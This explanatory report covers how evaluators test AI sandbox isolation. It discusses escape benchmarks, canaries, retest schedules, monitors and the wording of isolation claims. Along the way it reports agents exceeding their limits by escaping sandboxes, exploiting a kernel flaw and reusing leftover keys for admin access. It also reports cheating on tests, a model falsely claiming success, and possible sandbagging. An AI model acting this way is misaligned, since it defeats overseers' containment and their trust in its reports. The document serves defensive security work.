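The benchmark plants a weakness in the sandbox, so it is certain to be there, and then estimates how often a model can exploit it. Suppose an evaluator's own sandbox has a 5% chance of containing such a weakness. A model that can exploit it 20% of the time has a 1% chance of escaping, and a model that can always exploit it has a 5% chance. As models improve, the evaluator has to rely more on the weakness not being there.

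A score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether a sandbox is secure. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) likewise writes that cyber benchmark scores give no information about the containment around the model. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) includes this kind of mistake in its list of threats, where it describes decision-makers who treat a narrow experiment as certification.

The public scenarios also use documented types of weakness, which may have appeared in a model's training data. UK AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations. Neither set can directly measure how likely a model is to find a previously unknown flaw.

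The models did, however, find some gaps that nobody had planted. During development, they escaped in four ways that the designers hadn't intended, even though the designers were focused on escapes. The team had to close each gap.

### What a failed search shows

If a model tries to escape and fails, the sandbox may have no way out, or the model may have missed one. How much the failure shows depends first on the model's ability. On SandboxEscapeBench, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts, and Opus 4.5 escaped in about half. The weaknesses were there for both models, so a tester who had used only Haiku would have missed many that Opus could exploit.

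The success rate also rose with the token budget, roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. This was an average over many different weaknesses, and any single one may behave differently, so Marchand and colleagues warn against treating failure at a given budget as ruling out a vulnerability.

In 92% of its failed attempts, GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its token budget ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued to the limit. GPT-5.2 also refused 4 of the 18 scenarios in its first response, and used language resembling a refusal partway through about 46% of its attempts. It escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers couldn't determine why, but testing with GPT-5.2 alone would have made the same sandboxes look safer.

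UK AISI raises the possibility that a model could recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. An escape test is fairly easy to recognise because the prompt asks the model to escape.

Instructions can help or hinder an agent's attempts to escape. In one experiment, Marchand and colleagues told two models what kind of weakness the sandbox had. Opus 4.5's success rate roughly doubled on hard scenarios. GPT-5 improved at small budgets but changed little at larger ones, perhaps because the hint made it narrow its search too early. This is a reason to give the agent the findings from the configuration review in some escape attempts but not in others.

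As a positive control, the tester can plant a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox and see whether the model finds it. If the model misses it, its failure to find a way out of the real sandbox is little evidence that none exists. Finding it shows that the model can detect some weaknesses, but an unknown flaw may be much harder to find than a planted one.

A token placed outside the sandbox shows whether the model really got out. This matters because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts, and submitted an average of 21 incorrect answers per attempt. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend canaries, hidden random values that an honest agent would have no reason to see. Unlike a fixed probe, they work whichever route the agent takes. For example, if a canary from the dummy results database appears in the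 agent's output, the agent has reached the data, even if the tester doesn't know how. But a canary won't reveal an agent that reads the value but never repeats it, so the tester still needs access logs.

| How the search ended | What to record |
|---|---|
| The model returned a valid token from outside | Escaped |
| The model claimed success but had no token | Inconclusive until the tester has checked the logs |
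| The model refused or gave up early | Inconclusive |
| The sandbox crashed | Inconclusive, and a fault to investigate |
| The model used its budget, found nothing, and passed the positive control | No escape found by this model, with this budget and these instructions |

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the model, which makes sense when measuring the model's ability. But in a test of the sandbox, a crash is inconclusive because it ends the search early. Crashes typically came about a tenth of the way through an attempt.

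Even the last row in the table doesn't count as "blocked" on the scorecard, because no control was shown to stop a particular attempt. The result also applies only to the model that did the searching. An evaluator who plans to run a stronger model in the same sandbox should have that model search too, with at least as much effort as it can spend during the evaluation.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose using the cost of a search as a rough measure of security. An evaluator might consider the environment "effectively secure" if an agent has spent $10,000 trying to compromise it without success, though they say this is no guarantee. The amount also has to reflect how much the agents can spend during the evaluation. If an evaluator plans 5,000 runs at $5 each, the agents will have $25,000 in total, and they could spend any of it looking for a way out. The same $10,000 may also buy a much better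 search with next year's model.

### Does the sandbox have to be harder to break than the task?

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the evaluation environment "must be more secure than the target being tested". Their example is an agent looking for flaws in a well-vetted cryptographic library on an average Linux system. The agent may find it easier to escape its container and read the answer than to find a subtle flaw in the library. The score would then measure the agent's ability to break the sandbox, which isn't what the evaluator wanted to measure.

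The argument assumes the agent will take the easier route, and some evidence suggests it might. Every model in UK AISI's study of cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models weren't consistently better or worse. Good training could still make a model follow the rules when breaking them would be easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this an inner protection, as opposed to outer protections such as isolation. They think current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, which seems especially unwise when the evaluator has asked the model to think like an attacker.

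Taken literally, though, the requirement is very hard to meet. The target may be a single small program, while the environment includes a kernel, container software, a network plugin and often a package mirror. The target and the environment can also share a weakness. ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting, includes flaws in the Linux kernel. An agent that learns to exploit one could use it to escape from an ordinary container whose host has the same flaw. A virtual machine with its own kernel would add another barrier.

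An impossible task increases the risk of escape, because breaking out of any imperfect sandbox is then easier than solving the task. Checking that tasks are solvable is therefore partly a security measure, and it takes much less work than rebuilding the sandbox.

Nobody can measure the security of a sandbox and a target on a common scale, so an evaluator can't prove that escaping the sandbox is harder than solving the task. But the evaluator can compare budgets: if a model usually solves the task for $50 and can't break out for $10,000, escaping is probably harder for that model. This comparison isn't possible for tasks that no model has solved yet, which are often the ones evaluators care about most, because the cost of solving them is unknown.

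Stronger isolation also reduces performance, though some of the losses are small. *Airlock* (2026), from Imperial College London, describes a design where a second, hardware-isolated virtual machine handles all of an agent's network and storage traffic, so the network policies still apply if the agent takes over its own machine. File-system performance and delays for small messages worsened by less than 15%. Network bandwidth fell by half or more, but according to the paper this has little effect on typical agent tasks.

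Closing the network can also break tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project to train coding agents, blocked outbound traffic and access to cloud metadata in every sandbox. A few tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified then couldn't be graded, because even the correct solution failed. Removing these and a few tasks with unrelated defects left 483 of the 500. All 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, remained usable. Losing at most 17 of 500 tasks is a reasonable trade-off for stopping agents from downloading the answers.

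The stronger objection to isolation is that it makes tests less realistic, particularly cyber evaluations. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. UK AISI had allowed internet access for this reason. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reports that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August incident, tightened its controls on internet access, and resumed most evaluation activity around 1 October. Isolation can also affect how an agent behaves. UK AISI notes that an agent may infer from an almost empty sandbox that it is in a test.

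Abdelnabi and colleagues also see the appeal of testing agents against real, deployed systems, but point out that this gives up much of the safety of a controlled environment and makes results harder to compare. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks and adding new ones based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Before the run, an evaluator could also copy into the sandbox the tools an attacker would normally download. The agent still couldn't look up anything the evaluator hadn't thought to include, and there is little evidence so far of how much that lowers its score.

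## When should the test be repeated, and what may its report claim?

The scorecard for the fictional deployment describes configuration version 41 as tested on the morning of 2 December 2026. Even if every row is correct, a change made after the last probe could give the sandbox access to the production database by that afternoon.

### How a true pass goes out of date

On Hawk, a task's sandbox file sets its network policy, and METR notes that the task also determines which provider runs the sandbox. Editing a task can therefore let the agent reach a new network destination or move the evaluation to different infrastructure. Hawk's usual network guarantees don't automatically apply on Amazon EC2 or the cloud service Modal, and METR tells evaluators to verify isolation there before relying on it.

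Adding a permitted host can open a route to the database that the existing checks don't cover. For example, if the team adds an internal documentation server to the allowlist, all 96 checks still give their expected results, but the new server may be able to contact the results database, and nobody has probed from it.

A database move is harder to notice. If the results database moves to 10.20.9.30 and the test still probes 10.20.4.15, the policy drops the packets, the plugin logs the drop, and the row passes every day. Only one of the controls described earlier would fail, the probe of the same address from a permitted pod. The tester can avoid this problem by reading the address from the runner's settings at the start of each test.

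Software updates can change how a network plugin treats a policy, but leaving software unchanged isn't safe either. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents noticed a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel of the machine they were running on, and used the flaw to take over that machine. Once the flaw was public, an earlier test of that boundary was out of date, even if nobody at OpenAI had changed anything. The same day, agents in a separate run used key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage to regain administrator access.

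OpenAI concludes that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, partly because gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A rough calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the team makes five relevant changes a week, and each has a 1% chance of opening a forbidden path that nobody notices:

| Time since the last test | Changes | Chance that at least one opened a path |
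|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 5% |
| Four weeks | 20 | 18% |
| Six months | 130 | 73% |
| One year | 260 | 93% |

The 1% is invented, and real changes aren't independent. But even at a tenth of that rate, the chance after a year would be about 23%.

### How often to test

| When | Faults it adds to those caught | What it still misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At setup | Design mistakes; a plugin that doesn't enforce policies | Every later change | High, but paid once; includes the full matrix and deliberate faults in a test copy |
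| Before each evaluation | Changes since the last test | Faults in individual sandboxes; changes during the run | Minutes per evaluation |
| At the start of each sandbox | A missing label; a late policy; one badly configured machine | Changes later in the run | Seconds per sandbox, many thousands of times |
| Continuously | Changes during the run | Paths that open and close between probes | Constant traffic, log entries and false alarms |

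At the speed of the Kubernetes prototype described earlier, the 96-check matrix would take about 36 seconds. Running it at the start of each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have used about 1,400 hours of sandbox time, while running five critical checks each time would have used about 75. The real figures could be higher because blocked probes often have to wait for a timeout. Either option would probably add little to the resources needed to run the agents, but a login attempt on the production database at every launch would annoy the people who read its logs, so the launch check can use the test server in the same subnet.

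Continuous probes shouldn't run inside the agent's container, because the agent could read the probe's list of forbidden addresses or make the probe always fail. A separate pod with the same labels, image and runtime is safer, though it will miss a fault that affects only the agent's pod.

A probe at launch can test the wrong policy. Tensorlake's *Dynamic network policies in Harbor* describes how its sandboxes can change the network policy between phases of a single run in Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks. In the example, the sandbox has public internet access during the agent's setup, an allowlist while the agent works, and no network during grading. A probe at launch would connect to the internet and one during grading would be blocked, so neither would test the policy that applies while the agent works. The tester needs to probe after the switch to the allowlist and before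 the agent's first command. Public access also returns briefly between the agent's work and the grading, so the tester should check whether a program the agent left running could use it.

The fictional deployment could sensibly run the full matrix at setup and after any configuration change, the critical rows before each evaluation, and a handful of probes at each launch. The full matrix should also run on a fixed date, perhaps weekly, because things outside the recorded configuration, such as the database's firewall and the mirror's software, can change while the sandbox stays at version 41.

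### Why a failed or missing test should stop the run

In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance of an open path from 5% to 0.5%. If the test doesn't run, the chance stays at 5%. It may well be higher, because the same mistake can both keep the test from running and leave a path open. For example, somebody who sets up a new cluster in a hurry may forget both the probe and the network policy.

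The program that launches evaluations can enforce the rule:

```
card = latest scorecard for this sandbox

if card is missing:                                  do not start
if card.configuration is not the current version:    do not start
if card is older than the permitted age:             do not start
if card.verdict is not PASS:                         do not start

start the evaluation
```

An error in this program should also prevent the start. Hawk already does something similar, according to METR's *Hardening High Risk Evals*. If a task file gives one container a network connection but has no network setting for another, Hawk rejects the file instead of filling in the missing setting.

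The main objection to frequent testing is that most of the alarms would be false. Suppose 0.5% of sandboxes have an open path when the team tests again, and the test catches 90% of those but also wrongly fails 2% of closed sandboxes. Out of 1,000 tests, about 4.5 failures would be real and about 20 would be false, so more than four in five stops would be unnecessary. People who see that many false alarms will start to override them.

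A false alarm usually takes only minutes to check by repeating the failed row with better logging, while a missed opening can cause a stranger to lose data. An evaluator can allow overrides if a named person has to give a reason in the scorecard. If overrides become common, the team should fix the test.

The same reasoning applies once agents are running. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert from its monitoring of models' written reasoning is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

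Operators must also be able to stop a run in practice. *Securing AI testing environments* advises giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Ending the agent's process doesn't cancel a password the agent has already copied elsewhere.

### What evaluators have committed to

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks partners who run cyber evaluations on its less restricted models to verify the sandbox's network configuration "before every evaluation begins", and says it follows the same practices internally. This check is separate from having the model try to escape.

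The request doesn't specify how to verify the configuration, so a partner could comply by reading a settings file. A live probe with an agreed expected result would meet the commitment much better. Anthropic hasn't published results from these checks.

OpenAI's plan is broader and includes automated probers that regularly test whether controls work, and tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them. High-risk code also gets two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another at the cluster. Much of this work was still in progress when OpenAI published its technical report on the incident.

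Having two layers makes the sandbox safer but harder to test. If the sandbox's own policy drops a probe, the probe never reaches the cluster's firewall, so the test passes even if that firewall is switched off. If each layer independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But if the firewall has already failed without anyone noticing, the chance is 5%. To test the firewall, the tester has to turn off the policy in a test copy of the sandbox and probe again.

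Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency released advice on securing sandboxes during model tests. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject, but it is voluntary.

### Payment cards: a test every six or twelve months

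Many companies that handle payment cards already have to test isolation on a schedule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that use segmentation, which separates the systems that hold card data from the rest of the network, to test that separation at least once every 12 months and after any change to it. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, have to test every six months. The council reasons that their networks tend to be larger and change more often, so segmentation is more likely to fail.

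This version was still current in June 2026, when the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on whether to revise it. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council also asked whether any requirements need attention because of AI.

The tests must cover every segmentation control in use and confirm that the card systems are isolated from everything outside the standard's scope. The tester can be an employee but must be organisationally independent. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), the interval between tests must not exceed six months.

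A company can't make up for a missed test by backdating a later one. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a compensating control be used* says an assessor may still accept the company as compliant if it missed the test because of an exceptional circumstance, has since completed the test successfully, and has taken steps to prevent a repeat. "Poor security practices" don't count as exceptional. WithPCI's *Description of Timeframes Used in PCI DSS Requirements*, an unofficial copy of part of the standard, adds that companies need a process that promptly notifies them of any missed activity. Evaluators could usefully copy that rule, since a test that stops running produces no failures to alert them.

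The intervals are far too long for AI evaluations, because a sandbox may exist for only a few hours and its configuration may change several times a week. The requirement to retest after any change suits AI evaluations much better. Testing at a fixed interval is then a backstop for changes that nobody noticed. The council recommends that service providers test as often as possible.

Part of the difference is effort. The council describes penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system as an intruder would, as highly manual. It also writes that such a test has no "pass" or "fail", and that finding nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. This seems right for an open-ended search, but probing a fixed list gives a definite answer for each item. The council also treats isolation as having a definite answer, since its segmentation requirement has the tester confirm that the controls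 are effective.

### Probes and monitors

A probe can find an open path before anyone uses it, while a monitor, which watches traffic or an agent's actions, can detect use of a path that no tester thought to try.

| Situation | Isolation probe | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An open path that no agent has used | Finds it, if it is on the list | Finds nothing |
| A path that opens during a run | Misses it until the next test | Can detect its first use |
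| A route through the package mirror | Misses it unless the tester also probes from the mirror | Can detect unusual requests, if it covers the mirror |
| Harmful use of a permitted website | Reports "reached", as expected | Detects it only by examining what the agent does there |
| Activity that leaves no log | Doesn't cover it | Misses it |

A monitor may also send an alert too late. At UK AISI, the alert came three days after the harmful activity. UK AISI made real-time monitoring a condition of restarting its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

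When Anthropic's new monitor detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made this judgement after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Such monitors can also miss cases like the Mythos 5 incident.

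Payment-card companies must both test segmentation and monitor all traffic at the edge of the card network and at critical points inside it. They must also alert staff to suspected intrusions. According to the council's guidance, the damage depends largely on how long an intruder goes undetected.

Isolation probes can also test the monitor. When a probe tries to contact the results database from the agent container, the attempt should fail and raise an alert. If the policy blocks it without an alert, the isolation row still passes, but the team has learned that an agent could try the same thing unnoticed. The tester should tell the people on call that a test is due, but not exactly when, because they may otherwise learn to dismiss every alert that arrives at the usual time.

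### What the result may claim

DreamBench-SWE is a benchmark that tests whether coding agents remember information from earlier sessions on a project. Success depends on hidden details, so an agent could cheat if it could open the benchmark's files. In *DreamBench-SWE*, Singh (2026) reports that the agents ran in containers whose file systems left out the hidden tests, the reference solutions and the records of each session, but adds, "we do not claim network isolation".

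Without that clause, many people would take "the agents ran in isolated containers" to mean that the agents were offline. Singh's wording shows which way of cheating the containers prevented and which they didn't address. Singh also discloses that the containers held login material for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it was needed, and excludes any record marked "isolation_unavailable", so a run that lost its isolation can't count towards the results. The complete conditions of the main study had no excluded records.

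A statement for the fictional deployment could read:

> On 2 December 2026, between 10:02 and 10:13, the evaluation team ran 12 connection checks under configuration version 41. Eleven passed, none failed and one was inconclusive. The network policy blocked direct connections from the agent container to the results database (10.20.4.15, TCP port 5432), a test server in the same subnet, the cloud metadata address, the Kubernetes API, a second sandbox, and a test server on the public internet. It also blocked direct connections from the task container to the results database and the public test server. For each blocked check, the network plugin logged the drop, and the same kind of probe worked on an open path. In the inconclusive check, the task container's connection to the metadata address timed out with no log entry. The evaluation will not start until the team has resolved this check.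 The checks did not cover IPv6, indirect paths through the package mirror, tools on the model provider's servers, credentials inside the containers, or escape from a container to its host. The result expires when the configuration changes or at the end of 2 December, whichever comes first.

An overclaiming version of the same result is much shorter:

> Our sandbox is secure. It passed all isolation tests, and agents cannot access production data or the internet.

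Calling the sandbox "secure" would include protection against escapes to the host and stolen credentials, which the team didn't test. Saying it "passed all" checks would be false because one was inconclusive. "Production data" could include customers' records and other companies' databases, but the team probed only its own results database and that database's subnet. Saying the sandbox "cannot" reach production data would claim a permanent property based on a few connections blocked on one morning. Without a date or version, nobody can tell when the claim stopped being true.

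People will often quote only one sentence of the report, so the team should write one for them to quote: "On 2 December, under configuration version 41, our sandbox's network policy blocked direct connections to the results database and to a test server on the public internet."
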